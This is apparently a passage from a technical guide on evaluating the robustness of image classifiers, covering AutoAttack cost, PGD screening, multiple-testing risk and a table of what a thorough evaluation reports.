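A full evaluation can take a lot of computation. If 4,500 of 10,000 images survive AutoAttack, Square Attack alone has run the network at least 22.5 million times. A study that trains thousands of networks can't easily do this for each of them.

An evaluation can use a short PGD attack to screen out weak networks and run AutoAttack only on the rest. If a network's robust accuracy under the short attack is already lower than the random baseline's under AutoAttack on the same images, a stronger attack on that network can't raise it above the baseline. Networks with almost no robustness are also quick to test in full, because AutoAttack's first attack breaks nearly every image and leaves few for the later attacks. For a small project, testing a few networks properly is a better use of computation than testing many with a weak attack.

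An evaluation can't test every possible shift. A model that passes tests on fog, new cameras and two kinds of attack may still fail on snow, and Croce and colleagues concede that a good RobustBench score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. Adding tests also makes a false success more likely. If a selection rule is no better than random selection, 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent win.

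An evaluation should tie its tests to a stated use. For example, a team that classifies road images can list the weather, cameras and attackers it expects, choose one main measure in advance, and reserve at least one type of data shift for the final test. It can then report robustness under the conditions it tested and name the important ones it did not. Some risks remain unmeasured, but this is more informative than a single accuracy figure on the original test set.

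The table lists what such an evaluation needs. A project with no plausible attacker could leave out the adversarial tests, as long as it makes no claim about adversarial robustness.

| Part | What to report | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | Accuracy before and after retraining | A gain on new data cost nothing on the old data |
| Corruptions | Accuracy by type and strength, including unseen types | Learning one corruption protects against others |
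| Natural shift | Accuracy on inputs from a new source | Handling artificial changes means handling real ones |
| Label shift | Accuracy for each class and under different mixes | A change in the mix is a change in the network |
| Rare groups | Accuracy on enlarged samples of each group | A good average means every group is safe |
| Stored adversarial set | Accuracy on old failures | Retraining fixed failures that remain |
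| Fresh attack | AutoAttack or an equivalent on the retrained network | Correcting old failures makes the network robust |
| New attack types and sizes | Robust accuracy for each type and size | Resistance to one attack extends to all |
| Adaptive attack | The lowest robust accuracy found and the attacks tried | Surviving a standard attack proves robustness |
| Random selection | Several draws with equal labels and training | Careful selection caused a gain that any new data would give |
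| Reference networks | Clean and robust accuracy with adversarial training, and with further training but no new inputs | A small gain is a strong defence, or extra training is a better selection |
| Separate test set and repeated runs | Number of inputs, number of runs and an interval for the difference | Overlap or chance is an improvement |
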